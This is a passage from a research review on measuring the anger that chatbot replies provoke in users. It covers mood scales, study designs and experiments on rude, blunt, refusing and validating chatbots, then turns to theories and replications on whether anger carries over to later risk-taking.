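Suppose a chatbot makes 95 of 100 users slightly calmer, by 2 points each, and makes the other five 38 points angrier. The average change is

(95 × −2 + 5 × 38) / 100 = 0

A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the chatbot had no emotional effect, even though five people may have left furious. Strong reactions may well be concentrated in a few users. Phang and colleagues, for example, found emotional content in over half of the conversations of a few heavy users, but in almost none of the conversations of most other users.

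Developers should therefore also report the share of users whose anger rises past a set threshold. That share needs a comparison group too, as research on psychotherapy shows. *Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Generalized Anxiety Disorder in Nationwide Routine Care* cites an analysis of earlier trials in which 5.8% of patients in online therapy got reliably worse, compared with 17.4% of patients on waiting lists. Without the waiting-list figure, the 5.8% might be mistaken for harm caused by the therapy. *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* also found less deterioration among people who got therapy than in control groups, with an odds ratio of 0.62 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.83), where 1 would mean no difference.

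If 7% of users pass the threshold after the tested output and 2% after the comparison, the excess is 5 percentage points. This is a net figure, so the output might have pushed 6% of users over the threshold and kept 1% below it. Researchers can't distinguish that from pushing 5% over and keeping none below, because each person gets only one of the two replies. Small excesses also take large studies to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 7% and 2%, researchers need about 270 people in each group. For a difference between 3% and 2%, they need about 3,800 in each group.

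Researchers should preregister how large a change in emotion must be to count. One candidate is the smallest change that people notice. Anvari and Lakens, in *Using Anchor-Based Methods to Determine the Smallest Effect Size of Interest*, estimated this for the PANAS, a questionnaire in which people rate 20 mood words from 1 to 5. They had 775 people fill it in twice, two or five days apart, and the second time also asked whether they felt more negative than before. The average negative score rose by 0.33 points more among people who felt "a little more negative" than among those who felt "the same" (95% interval 0.23 to 0.43).

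Individuals varied widely around that average, and some people's scores moved in the opposite direction from the change they reported. Their reports of change also reflected how they felt at the time much more than how they had felt days earlier. Anvari (2023), in *Validity of the Anchor in Estimating the Smallest Subjectively Experienced Difference*, found a similar pattern over a one-day gap and warned against using that study's estimates as thresholds elsewhere. A chatbot experiment could ask about change minutes after the first rating, when people should better remember how they felt. But a noticeable change is still far from severe distress, so a test for harm would also need a higher threshold, such as the level of anger at which people start to make different choices. No known study has located that level for anger caused by a chatbot.

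### Questionnaires

The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS) is among the most widely used mood questionnaires in psychology. In *Development and Validation of Brief Measures of Positive and Negative Affect*, Watson, Clark and Tellegen (1988) built it from a list of 60 mood words, keeping ten that tracked only positive mood and ten that tracked only negative mood. Adding up the ten negative ratings gives a total between 10 and 50.

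The usual measure of a scale's reliability is *Cronbach's alpha*, which is close to 1 when people who give one word a high rating also tend to give the others high ratings. For the negative words, rated for how people felt "right now", alpha was 0.85. That is good, but it shows only that the ratings are correlated, not that they measure anger.

Only two of the ten words, "hostile" and "irritable", describe anger. Four describe fear or nervousness. Suppose one user rates "hostile" and "irritable" 4 and everything else 1, while another rates "scared" and "afraid" 4 and everything else 1. Both score 16. If anger and fear have opposite effects on risk-taking, one user would become more willing to take risks and the other less, despite their equal scores. A reply that replaced users' fear with anger might not change the total.

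The total also obscures changes in anger, because only two of its ten words are about anger. If a user's ratings of both words rise from 1 to 2, the average of the ten ratings rises by only 0.2, less than the 0.33 change that people noticed in Anvari and Lakens' study. The negative total is therefore unsuitable for measuring whether a chatbot angers people, although it is a reasonable measure of general distress.

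It is also too imprecise to show which individuals became upset. Psychotherapy researchers often use a formula from Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax to decide whether one patient's change is larger than measurement error would explain. *Negative and Positive Affect Regulation in a Transdiagnostic Internet-Based Protocol* used their criteria to sort patients into recovered, improved, stable and deteriorated on the PANAS, among other scales. The smallest reliable change is

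1.96 × SD × √(2 × (1 − reliability))

where SD is the standard deviation. With the standard deviation of 5.4 and alpha of 0.85 that Watson and colleagues report for feelings "right now", it comes to about 6 points on the total, or 0.6 per word. That is nearly twice the average change that people notice, so many users could feel worse without their scores proving it.

Most people also start near the bottom of the scale. The average total in Watson and colleagues' sample, mostly students, was 14.8, so scores could rise much further than they could fall. A chatbot that calmed its users could therefore appear to have almost no effect.

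Several scales come closer to anger.

| Scale | Words | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| PANAS, all negative words | distressed, upset, hostile, irritable, scared, afraid, ashamed, guilty, nervous, jittery | 0.85 |
| PANAS, "upset" part | irritable, ashamed, guilty, hostile, upset, distressed | 0.74 |
| PANAS, "afraid" part | scared, nervous, jittery, afraid | 0.86 |
| Hostility scale of the PANAS-X, a longer version | angry, irritable, hostile, scornful, disgusted, loathing | not given |
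| Three anger words, rated 1 to 9 | angry, furious, mad | 0.91 before, 0.99 after |
| Three anger words, rated 0 to 4 | enraged, angry, mad | 0.85 before, 0.96 after |

*An Experimental Examination of the Interaction between Mood Induction Task and Personality* used a split into "upset" and "afraid", which separates anger from fear but groups anger with guilt and shame, in which people blame themselves. In the version listed by Medical Data Models (2020), an online collection of questionnaires, the hostility scale has no words for fear or guilt but adds contempt and disgust.

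The three-word scales are the most direct. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk-Taking* (Ferrer, Maclay and colleagues, 2017) used "angry", "furious" and "mad" to check whether an experiment had made people angry. The scale's alpha was 0.99, which means the three words were almost interchangeable, but this figure comes from only 14 people. A high alpha also doesn't show that the scale can detect weak emotions, since a user whom a chatbot has mildly irritated will probably not report being furious. *Angry Women Are More Trusting* measured ten emotions with three words each, and alpha for boredom was only 0.45 at the first measurement, so three words are not always enough for a reliable scale.

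Whether a study detects a change in emotion can depend on which emotion words it asks people to rate. In *Is there prejudice from thin air?*, researchers tried to make some participants angry, then had everyone rate seven feelings from 1 to 9. "Angry" averaged 3.58 in the anger group and 2.03 in the neutral group, but "annoyed", "frustrated" and "irritated" did not differ significantly between the groups. If the researchers had asked only about irritation, they would have concluded that the attempt had failed.

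Ludlage's thesis also shows why researchers should report each emotion separately. Its shortened PANAS had six negative words, including "angry", which is not in the original PANAS. People who believed they were chatting with a human reported significantly more anger than people who believed they were chatting with a bot, but the negative total did not differ significantly. A real effect may not have shown up in the total. The difference in anger could also be due to chance, because Ludlage tested twelve words separately and only "angry" differed significantly by the partner's supposed identity.

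A chatbot study should ask people to rate "angry" and "irritated" separately, along with words for fear and sadness, and then say what or whom they are angry at. Otherwise, someone angry at a landlord after getting good legal advice would look the same as someone angry at the chatbot.

Open questions can reveal the reasons behind a rating. Ludlage asked people, "What did you think of this conversation / how did it make you feel?" before showing them any mood words, so they described their feelings without a list that suggested "angry" to them. Some found the rude chatbot funny and others found it offensive, a difference that an average would hide.

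Such answers are hard to turn into evidence. Ludlage had a language model summarise each group's answers three times, and the pattern was the same each time. The model was consistent, but it could have repeated the same mistake. A stronger method is to have two people label every answer independently, without knowing which chatbot the participant used, and to report how often they agree. Even then, a short answer such as "it was fine" may mean that the participant was calm or wanted to finish the survey.

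### Measurements during the conversation

A rating at the end of a conversation can miss anger that rose and then faded. Suppose a user rates their anger after each of five replies as 10, 15, 60, 45 and 20. The final rating is only 10 points above the first, but the peak is 50 points above it. If the user could have cancelled a contract or sent a furious email after the third reply, the peak matters more than the final rating.

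To track how a user's emotions change during a conversation, researchers can ask a single question, such as "How angry are you right now?", after every few replies. The answers show when anger rises and which replies came just before. But the interruptions make the conversation less natural, and people may start to repeat their last answer. Cronbach's alpha can't be calculated for a single question, so researchers would have to check its reliability in other ways, such as by comparing it with a longer scale at the end.

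The measures in existing chatbot studies don't fill this gap. Ludlage's "maximum emotion" was each person's highest rating of any emotion, pleasant or unpleasant, after the chat ended, so someone who was very enthusiastic got the same score as someone who was very angry. Participants in Phang and colleagues' trial rated valence and arousal after each day's required session, but these ratings barely separate anger from fear.

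Sensors can measure physical responses without interrupting the user. A light sensor on the wrist or finger detects the pulse, and electrodes on the skin measure how well it conducts electricity, which increases with sweating. *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation* cites a review of 134 studies in which anger typically raised heart rate and made the intervals between heartbeats less variable. The studies provoked emotions in very different ways and measured responses over periods ranging from half a second to five minutes, so no single reliability figure applies to all of them.

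The main problem with measuring heart rate and sweating is that neither is specific to anger. Fear and excitement can also make the heart beat faster, and laughing at a chatbot's insult may make someone sweat as much as resenting it. Coffee and movement affect the readings too. Sensors are therefore most useful alongside ratings, to show when a reaction began and how long it lasted.

*Force production parameters as behavioural measures for anger expression and control* describes three levels of emotional response: feelings, bodily responses and behaviour. The study measures anger in behaviour by the force with which people stamp, strike and shout. Most chatbot users only type, so their writing is the closest equivalent to such behaviour.

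The simplest way to infer emotion from writing is to look up each word in a dictionary of emotional ratings. Tadić and colleagues used one with 1,034 common words, rated from 1 to 9 for qualities including valence (pleasantness) and arousal. "Victory" has a valence of 8.32 and "shark" 3.65. A program averages the ratings of the words in a message, so it can score a cheerful question about sharks as unpleasant. A simple version also misses sarcasm and negation, so it may treat "not happy" as happy.

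Different dictionaries can also produce results that appear to conflict for the same messages. Anger is normally a high-arousal emotion, but when people talked to the confrontational bot, one dictionary found more anger-related words in their messages while another scored the messages lower on arousal. Tadić and colleagues suggest that people became passive, but the conflict may also come from the dictionaries.

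Language models can take context into account. Phang and colleagues used one to answer yes-or-no questions about conversations, such as whether a user was seeking support, and the answers correlated with what users said in a survey. They screened for five broad themes (loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence), so a test for anger would need new questions and a new check against users' own ratings. They flagged a whole conversation if any single message was flagged, which makes false alarms more likely in long conversations.

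Every text-based method also depends on users expressing their feelings in writing. An angry user may stay polite, or may close the window without writing anything, so the strongest reactions may leave no text to score.

### Timing, guesswork and the effect of asking

Anger fades, so a rating best reflects how angry someone is when they give it. In their first experiment, Ferrer and colleagues had people write about something that had made them angry and then do a gambling task. They expected the anger to weaken, so partway through they asked participants to think about the event again. The 14 people who rated their anger a second time did so at the end of the experiment, so their ratings can't show how angry people would have been without the reminder. Researchers who want to explain a choice people make after talking to a chatbot should measure anger just after the conversation in some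 participants and just before the choice in others, with no reminder in between.

Repeating a questionnaire creates a different problem, because people may report more negative feelings the first time they fill one in. *Bias in Self-Reports* (Anvari, Efendic and colleagues, 2023) tested this by recruiting people on the same day and randomly assigning them to start a day apart. On the day when both groups answered, first-timers averaged 2.01 on the negative part of the PANAS, while second-timers averaged 1.81 (d = 0.26). Because assignment was random, only chance or the earlier survey should have made the groups differ. *Initial elevation bias in subjective reports* (2018) had found the same bias in four studies, but *Little evidence for consistent initial elevation bias* found no reliable sign of it for negative feelings in seven studies that sampled people's moods repeatedly in daily life.

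If the bias also occurs over a few minutes, a chatbot that had no effect on users' emotions could appear to calm them, and one that slightly annoyed them could appear harmless. A comparison group that fills in the same questionnaires at the same times removes most of this problem, because the bias affects both groups and cancels out when researchers subtract one group's change from the other's.

Participants may also guess what a study is about and give the answers they think the researchers want. Before the first chat, Tadić and colleagues showed people the statements they would later rate, including "I noticed a negative emotional change in myself during the interaction." Each person then chatted with all three bots, so the study's purpose was fairly easy to guess.

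Ludlage gave each person only one chatbot, which makes the study's purpose harder to guess, and argued that the answers were honest, since the partner's supposed identity affected only anger. That argument is weak because a participant who guessed that the rude chatbot was supposed to be infuriating would exaggerate their anger in particular. Researchers can make guessing less likely by presenting the study as a test of how useful the replies are and mixing the anger questions with others. Afterwards, they can ask participants what they thought the purpose was and check whether the effect is larger among those who guessed correctly.

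Reporting an emotion can change it, even when the person answers honestly. Kassam and Mendes (2013), in *The Effects of Measuring Emotion*, gave people a difficult maths task designed to make them feel either angry or ashamed, and recorded their cardiovascular responses. Half the participants reported their emotions throughout, while the other half filled in an unrelated questionnaire. In the anger condition, those who reported their emotions had a different kind of cardiovascular response from those who did not, but there was no significant difference in the shame condition.

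Asking people to rate their anger can be a particular problem for research on whether anger changes later choices. If reporting anger changes the anger, it may also change the choice. A study that questioned everyone could then find an effect that ordinary users would not experience, or miss one that they would. Researchers can check for this by questioning only a random half of each group about their feelings and then comparing the later choices of both halves. The half who never rated their anger would be closer to ordinary users, who aren't asked to rate theirs after an infuriating reply.

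## What experiments show about chatbots and anger

Several experiments have compared how people feel after different chatbot replies, and a few included questions specifically about anger. None examined whether those feelings affected a later, unrelated choice.

### Rude chatbots

The most direct test comes from Ludlage's thesis, in which 104 people chatted for just over four minutes with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Ludlage randomly assigned each person to a polite or rude version of the model, and to instructions that described it as either a chatbot or another participant.

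The polite version made friendly small talk about hobbies and routines. The rude version was instructed to annoy people by being sarcastic, finding something to disagree about and, if necessary, bringing up politics or religion. Ludlage ruled out slurs, threats and hate speech but allowed milder insults. One sample line described sport as "overpaid idiots running around", which a toxicity classifier might well flag.

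Afterwards, people rated how far they agreed that they had felt each emotion during the chat, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Supposed partner | Tone | People | Irritable | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Polite | 35 | 2.14 | 1.49 |
| Chatbot | Rude | 25 | 3.44 | 2.64 |
| Human | Polite | 24 | 2.08 | 1.58 |
| Human | Rude | 20 | 4.15 | 3.65 |

Rudeness raised both ratings by more than a point, far more than chance would explain. The midpoint of the scale is 3, so on average, people who knew their rude partner was a chatbot agreed that they had felt irritable but slightly disagreed that they had felt angry. Those who thought the rude partner was human agreed with both statements.

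Ludlage concluded that the partner's supposed identity did not affect people's emotions, except for anger. Nearly all of the difference in anger was between the two rude groups. People may take rudeness less seriously when they think it comes from a machine. The extra anger may instead have come from what the rude "human" wrote, because its instructions were harsher. They told it to make people "genuinely upset", to double down if they reacted emotionally and to escalate if they stayed calm. The rude "chatbot" had no such instructions.

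The study has other weaknesses. Most participants were young and highly educated, and they didn't rate their anger before the chat. The rude version argued more, but it also raised touchier topics, which may have added to the anger. Only 45 people completed a rude chat, compared with 59 who completed a polite one, and Ludlage doesn't explain the imbalance. Random assignment alone would produce four groups at least this uneven about one time in five. But some people may have quit the rude chats, and if they were the angriest, the true effect is larger than the table shows.

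Older experiments on rude dialogue systems have produced conflicting results on whether rudeness upsets people. In the experiment that Tadić and colleagues describe, people reported a more negative change in their emotions after seven minutes with the confrontational bot than with the friendly or neutral one, even though they knew it was a machine. Skowron, Rank and colleagues (2014), in *Applying a Text-Based Affective Dialogue System in Psychological Research*, got the opposite result with versions of the same system. They had 48 students in Bremen chat for two minutes each with a rude and a neutral version, as if meeting a stranger online. In one chat, the rude version told a student "you look so underage!" and called Germany "Pathetic."

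The students enjoyed the rude version more, rating it 5.17 out of 7 against 3.63 for the neutral one. They also reported a less negative change in their emotions after talking to it (3.65 against 5.30). Another 34 students read the conversations and judged the rude version ruder but no funnier. Skowron and colleagues suggest that the neutral version was dull and that mild provocation was entertaining in such a short chat. In the earlier experiment, the bot played a bartender serving a customer, and people may expect better manners from someone in that role.

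Boredom is a plausible explanation. The students rated negative change in general, so someone bored by the neutral version could have reported such a change without being angry. But boredom doesn't easily explain why participants in a smaller follow-up rated the neutral version as ruder than the other, by 5.05 to 3.00. Accidentally swapping the two versions' labels in the data would produce the same pattern, so the finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

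Skowron and colleagues also tested neglect. A bot playing a bartender chatted for 15 minutes with pairs of students, 85 in all. It gave one student in each pair shorter answers, never started a conversation with them and, after their first few messages, ignored about one message in ten. The neglected students noticed that the bot paid more attention to their partners, but the emotions they reported did not differ significantly from their partners'. Short answers may not bother people much when nothing depends on them and there is someone else to talk to, but a customer trying to get a refund is in a different position.

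### Correct advice, bluntly put

The clearest evidence that a reply can anger people without insulting them comes from Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?* They asked 158 people in the United States to imagine two situations in which they were about to go against advice they had already decided to follow. In one, a person with high blood pressure who had resolved to eat better was planning a large fast-food meal. Participants told a chatbot about the plan, and GPT-4o replied in one of three randomly assigned styles:

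- **Direct:** The chatbot told people what not to do and what to do. For example, it told someone not to buy a larger television, then added, "You should save your money instead."
- **Polite:** The chatbot suggested an alternative, often as a question, and left the choice to the user.
- **Hesitant:** The chatbot pretended to let a criticism slip out before correcting itself, as in "a, um, less necessary—I mean—a large TV".

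The direct advice was correct in these situations, since it matched what the imagined person had resolved to do. It contained no insults, threats or obscenities. After each conversation, people rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the message had made them feel angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated, and the researchers averaged the four ratings into an anger score. They also had people rate whether the message had threatened their freedom to choose, for example by trying to pressure or manipulate them. Psychologists call the urge to resist such pressure *reactance*.

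| Style | People | Anger | Threat to freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 51 | 2.45 | 2.75 |
| Hesitant | 52 | 2.39 | 2.83 |
| Polite | 55 | 1.73 | 2.00 |

People who got direct advice reported more anger than those who got polite advice, and the difference was between medium and large (d = 0.70). But all three groups averaged well below the scale's midpoint of 4, so even people who got direct advice tended to disagree that the message had angered them.

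A few people reacted more strongly. One wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm" despite knowing that its advice to go to bed was correct. The chatbot had advised on that same choice, so the example doesn't show that the anger would affect an unrelated decision.

The direct advice may have annoyed people partly because it rarely came with reasons. The researchers told the model it didn't need to give reasons in the direct style, but didn't tell it this for the other two. Missing reasons can't be the whole explanation, because the hesitant replies could include reasons and usually ended with a gentle suggestion, yet they angered people about as much as the direct ones. The direct and hesitant styles both involved open disapproval of the user's plan. One participant who got a hesitant reply wrote, "I did not need a lesson on spending." If others felt the same way, this is also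 evidence that lecturing people annoys them.

Some people found the polite advice bland or forgettable, and several found it condescending. But participants rated it more persuasive than the direct advice, by 3.44 to 2.62. The polite reply was about as truthful as the direct one and, judged by persuasiveness, more useful, so it is a fair comparison under the working definition of a harmful emotional effect. The extra anger was therefore avoidable, but it was far too mild to count as a harm unless it changed what someone did next.

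Each person rated two conversations, but the published margins of error seem to be calculated as if every rating came from a different person. If so, the results are less precise than they seem, but a difference this large would still be very unlikely to arise by chance if each person counted only once.

The bigger limitation is that participants were acting out someone else's situation. A person who has high blood pressure might much more strongly resent being told what to eat, or might be glad of the reminder. Cox and colleagues published all 316 messages that participants saw, so other researchers could run them through a toxicity classifier. If the direct and polite messages got similar scores, that would be good evidence that toxicity scores can miss a difference in how angry messages make participants.

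### Refusals and wrong answers

Research on refusals has mostly measured frustration or satisfaction, which overlap with anger but aren't the same. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to rate eight replies each. The same request could be innocent or harmful depending on the motive participants had to imagine, such as wanting classic jokes to compile a light-hearted book or to offend people. The replies ranged from a flat "I can't answer that" to a full answer. The frustration rating covered feeling blocked, disappointed or annoyed, so it included irritation, but a high rating could reflect disappointment alone.

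The imagined motive made almost no difference to people's reactions, which depended most on whether the reply matched what they had expected. Among the replies that withheld something, people reacted best to *partial compliance*, the researchers' term for giving general information but leaving out anything a person could act on. It reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

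But partial compliance is vague by design. The chatbot appears cooperative and never says it is holding anything back, so some people may have been less frustrated because they didn't realise it had refused. To judge whether a flat refusal does harm, it is fairer to compare it with an open refusal that points the user to something else, because a reply that hides a refusal is less truthful than one that admits it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a paper on how models decline requests, cites a 2024 study by Wester and colleagues in which people found brief denials more frustrating than ones that informed or redirected them. In the refund example, this suggests that naming someone to contact would make the refusal less frustrating, even though the customer still wouldn't get the money.

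People may prefer a wrong answer to a refusal. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 599 people each saw 18 chatbot replies to factual questions. The chatbot never refused, refused occasionally or refused often, depending on the group. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then with wrong answers, and least satisfied with refusals. They rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones, so they had not mistaken them for correct answers.

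Explaining a refusal, for instance by saying that the chatbot had found conflicting information, made people more satisfied when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. A test that shows each person a single refusal could therefore overestimate how much explanations help people who are refused often.

These ratings don't show how angry anyone was, because a person can be dissatisfied but calm. The questions also came from a standard test set, so wrong answers had no consequences for participants. Someone who misses a tax deadline because of a chatbot's mistake might be far angrier than someone it refused to help, but only after discovering the mistake, so a rating taken straight after the reply would miss that anger. Errors may still be a common cause of anger. Ludlage notes that earlier studies mostly found anger when a chatbot failed or misunderstood the user.

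### Replies that calm people down

A chatbot's wording can also reduce anger that something else caused. In *Managing Anger*, a preregistered study from the University of California, Los Angeles, Li and Shih asked 1,208 employed people in the United States to describe an incident at work that had made them angry. Each person then exchanged at least five rounds of messages with GPT-4o, which tried to help them see the incident differently. It might suggest, for example, that a rude colleague was dealing with personal problems.

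In half the groups, the chatbot also validated people's feelings by naming the emotion, saying it was understandable and claiming to share it. The researchers presented the chatbot either as an AI or as Emily Carter, a human expert with an invented LinkedIn profile. People rated their anger about the incident from 1 to 7 before and after the conversation.

| Supposed partner | Approach | People | Change in anger |
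|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Reinterpretation only | 283 | −0.92 |
| AI | Reinterpretation and validation | 302 | −1.18 |
| Human | Reinterpretation only | 316 | −1.24 |
| Human | Reinterpretation and validation | 307 | −1.49 |

Across all four groups, average anger fell from 5.31 to 4.10. The chatbot may not have caused the whole drop, because the experiment had no group that waited or wrote about the incident without chatting. Writing at least 80 words about an infuriating colleague probably stirs up anger, which may then fade without help. The chatbot also waited 30 to 50 seconds before each reply, so five replies gave people at least two and a half minutes to cool off.

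The evidence for the effect of validation is stronger, because participants were randomly assigned to receive it or not. Among people who knew they were talking to an AI, validation reduced anger by an extra 0.26 points (95% interval 0.02 to 0.49). This effect is small, and the data are also consistent with almost none. Validation made no significant difference to these two groups' scores on a short PANAS scale of general negative feelings.

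Presenting the chatbot as a human named Emily Carter reduced anger slightly more than validation did. GPT-4o wrote every reply, although UCLA Anderson Review's *AI Chatbots That Lead With Empathy Can Help Manage Workplace Anger* credits the largest drop to "a human being". The label's effect is less certain than validation's because the researchers excluded 87 people who didn't believe that Emily Carter was human, and made no matching exclusion in the AI groups. Those people may have been harder to calm than the ones who remained.

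Li and Shih's experiment shows that wording can lower anger as well as raise it, so a test should be able to detect changes in both directions. They did not assess whether the anger was justified, and a chatbot that talks someone into a kinder view of an abusive manager could leave that person worse off.

### How much anger, and for how long

The table compares the three studies that measured anger directly.

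| Reply | Compared with | Difference in anger | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude, argumentative chat with a known chatbot (Ludlage) | Polite small talk | +1.15 on a 5-point scale | 1.04 |
| The same, with a supposed human and harsher instructions (Ludlage) | Polite small talk | +2.07 on a 5-point scale | 2.06 |
| Blunt, correct advice (Cox and colleagues) | Polite advice | +0.72 on a 7-point scale | 0.70 |
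| Hesitant advice with a "slip" of criticism (Cox and colleagues) | Polite advice | +0.66 on a 7-point scale | 0.64 |
| Validation from a known AI (Li and Shih) | Reinterpretation only | −0.26 on a 7-point scale | −0.18 |

The thesis's figures are imprecise because its groups were small. For the known chatbot, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.6. The thesis also tested an extreme case, since few companies would instruct a chatbot to annoy its users. The advice experiment is closer to the choices developers make, such as how firmly a health assistant should speak. Reducing anger through validation was harder, because the anger was about a real incident that the chatbot hadn't caused.

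There is direct evidence that rudeness and blunt advice affect anger. For brief refusals, there is evidence of frustration and dissatisfaction, which makes anger likely but doesn't show how much there is. The experiments on wrong answers and neglect did not measure anger separately.

Far less is known about how long the anger lasts. In all of these experiments, people rated their feelings during the session, usually within minutes of the reply, and none of the researchers reports asking them again later. Ludlage asked only how people had felt during the chat, so some may have calmed down by the time they answered.

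Ludlage also told participants at the end that the chatbot had annoyed them on purpose. That is good research practice, but it probably removes much of the anger, and ordinary users never get such an explanation. To find out how long the anger lasts, researchers would have to ask participants about it again before explaining this. Anger that fades within ten minutes can only affect decisions people make in that time.

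## Why anger might change an unrelated decision

If a customer is still angry with a refund chatbot and the anger changes how they judge an investment, psychologists call the anger an *incidental emotion*, because it comes from something unrelated to the decision, and they call its influence *carry-over*. An *integral emotion* comes from the thing the person is deciding about. Fear of a volatile stock is integral to the decision to buy it and may be a sensible guide, because the stock could fall, whereas anger about a refund has no bearing on how the stock will perform.

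The best-known explanation for why anger carries over to unrelated decisions is the *appraisal-tendency framework*, which Lerner and Keltner (2000) proposed in *Beyond valence*. It predicts that anger makes later risks look smaller, while fear makes them look larger.

### How the theory gets from anger to risk

An *appraisal* is a person's interpretation of an event, including who caused it and whether anyone could have prevented it. In 1985 the psychologists Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth asked people to recall emotional experiences and rate the events on dimensions including pleasantness, certainty, control and responsibility. Anger and fear both came with unpleasant events. But angry people felt sure of what had happened, blamed someone else and thought people controlled the outcome, while frightened people felt uncertain and thought circumstances controlled it.

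In the case of the refund, the theory works like this:

1. The customer concludes that the company has refused a valid claim, is clearly at fault and could have decided otherwise.
2. This appraisal makes the customer angry, and the anger focuses the customer's attention on getting the money back.
3. Until the problem is resolved, the customer tends to see new situations in the same terms, even if they have nothing to do with the refund.
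4. The stock therefore seems more predictable and its outcome more controllable than it otherwise would, so buying it looks less risky.

The last step draws on research showing that people tend to see a hazard as riskier if its effects are uncertain or if they have no control over it. Anger should therefore reduce perceived risk on both counts, and fear should increase it.

*Feelings and Consumer Decision Making*, by Han, Lerner and Keltner, describes some limits on this influence. An emotion should affect only judgements related to its main appraisals, so anger should change how risky a stock looks but not, say, how attractive its logo is. The influence should also stop once someone solves the original problem or the person notices that the emotion is affecting them. A prompt refund might therefore protect the customer's savings. Researchers also have another reason to be careful about asking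 people how angry they are just before a question about risk, because asking could make them notice the anger and weaken its effect.

It is unclear how well the theory fits anger at a chatbot. A customer can blame a shop assistant who chose to refuse a refund, but someone who keeps getting the same useless replies from a chatbot may be just as angry and feel powerless. In Cox and colleagues' experiment, the blunt advice that made people angrier also made them feel their freedom was threatened, which is hard to reconcile with feeling in control. If anger at chatbots often comes with helplessness, the prediction that later risks will look smaller is much less certain.

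### Other explanations

Before 2000, most researchers compared good moods with bad ones. In a 1983 experiment, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read either upsetting or cheerful newspaper stories, then estimate how many people die each year from causes such as heart attacks. Those who had read the upsetting stories gave higher estimates. One explanation is that a bad mood brings bad memories to mind. Another is that people treat their mood as evidence, so someone who feels bad while thinking about heart attacks concludes that heart attacks are common. Under either explanation, anger should make risks look larger, as fear does.

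A more recent experiment, *The Influencing Mechanism of Incidental Emotions on Risk Perception*, recorded people's brain activity and found that those in a negative emotional state overestimated risk. That fits the older view, but the finding is about negative emotion in general, so it doesn't show whether anger is an exception.

Alternatively, arousal alone may explain the effect. If so, anger and fear should change judgements in the same direction, because both are high in arousal. Excitement and running up a flight of stairs should also have the same effect.

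Anger might also weaken self-control. In 1996, the psychologists Karen Leith and Roy Baumeister argued that upsetting, high-arousal moods have this effect. An angry investor could then judge a stock to be as risky as ever but buy it without thinking the decision through. If this account is right, researchers could detect the effect only by observing people's choices, not by asking them about risk.

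| Explanation | Perceived risk after anger | Perceived risk after fear | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisal tendencies | Smaller | Larger | Feelings of certainty and control account for the difference |
| All bad moods act alike | Larger | Larger | Sadness also makes risks look larger |
| Arousal alone | Same direction as fear | Same direction as anger | Exercise or excitement has the same effect |
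| Weaker self-control | Need not change | Need not change | Choices become riskier, but not if people must first think them through |

More than one of these explanations could be true. Anger could make a stock look safer and also make the investor less likely to think the purchase through.

### Angry people and people made angry

In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), Lerner and Keltner reported four studies. The first three used questionnaires to measure *dispositional* emotion, a person's general tendency to become angry or afraid. Only the fourth made people angry or afraid and then measured their judgements.

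In the first study, 75 students considered a disease expected to kill 600 people. They could choose a programme that would certainly save 200 or one with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Fearful students tended to prefer the certain option, while angry students were more willing to gamble. In the second study, 601 students judged how likely they were, compared with their peers, to experience events such as a heart attack or a rise in income. Angry students were more optimistic than fearful ones, and their estimates were closer to those of happy students.

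The third study tested the theory more directly. If anger works by making people feel more certain and in control, it should matter most for events where certainty and control are unclear. People know they can control whether they travel to Europe, for example, but may be less sure whether they can control having a heart attack. The researchers selected 118 people who scored high on anger, fear or happiness, and an experimenter questioned them face to face to discourage boasting. Angry and fearful people differed much more over the ambiguous events than over the clear-cut ones.

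The fourth study is the most relevant to chatbots because it tested the effect of making people angry. Angry people again gave more optimistic estimates than frightened people, and their greater sense of control statistically accounted for at least part of the difference. Certainty did not account for the difference in the same way, although it is equally important to the theory.

Lerner and Keltner argue that dispositional and momentary emotions should have similar effects, because people prone to fear also feel it more often and react more strongly to frightening things. This is reasonable, but people who anger easily may also differ from others in age, health, sex or past experience. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, a national survey experiment with 973 Americans after the attacks of 11 September 2001, found that men gave less pessimistic estimates of risk than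 women, and that differences in emotion explained 60 to 80% of the gap. Differences between angry and fearful people may therefore partly reflect differences between men and women.

The same survey experiment also evoked fear and anger in its participants. Fear raised their estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the opposite. The pattern was the same for emotions that people already felt. These results are stronger evidence than the student studies because the sample was larger and more varied.

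But Mayiwar and Björklund (2021), in *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All*, did not find the predicted difference when they tried to evoke the emotions. They ran three preregistered studies with 1,483 people in total. In the first, people who angered easily took more risks, but only if they rarely practised *distancing*, which means calming down by viewing a problem as if from far away. The second study didn't reproduce this pattern for anger. In the third, people thought about something in their current lives that made them angry or afraid, then completed tasks involving risky judgements and decisions. The two groups did not differ significantly. Their emotions may have been too weak, but the theory predicts that anger and fear push people in opposite directions, so comparing the two groups had a good chance of showing an effect.

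### What the replication found

Thousands of papers had cited the 2001 studies before anyone published a direct replication. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the first three studies online with 780 American adults. Their study was a registered report, meaning reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected data.

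The replication was done partly because some of the original evidence was weak. Lu and colleagues point out that the first and third studies had p-values of 0.055 and 0.08, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The original tests also counted only differences in the predicted direction, which makes the threshold easier to reach.

Lu and colleagues left the fourth study for later because they wanted to confirm the associations with disposition before evoking emotions in a laboratory. Their results therefore concern people who are often angry, and can't show what happens to someone a chatbot has just angered.

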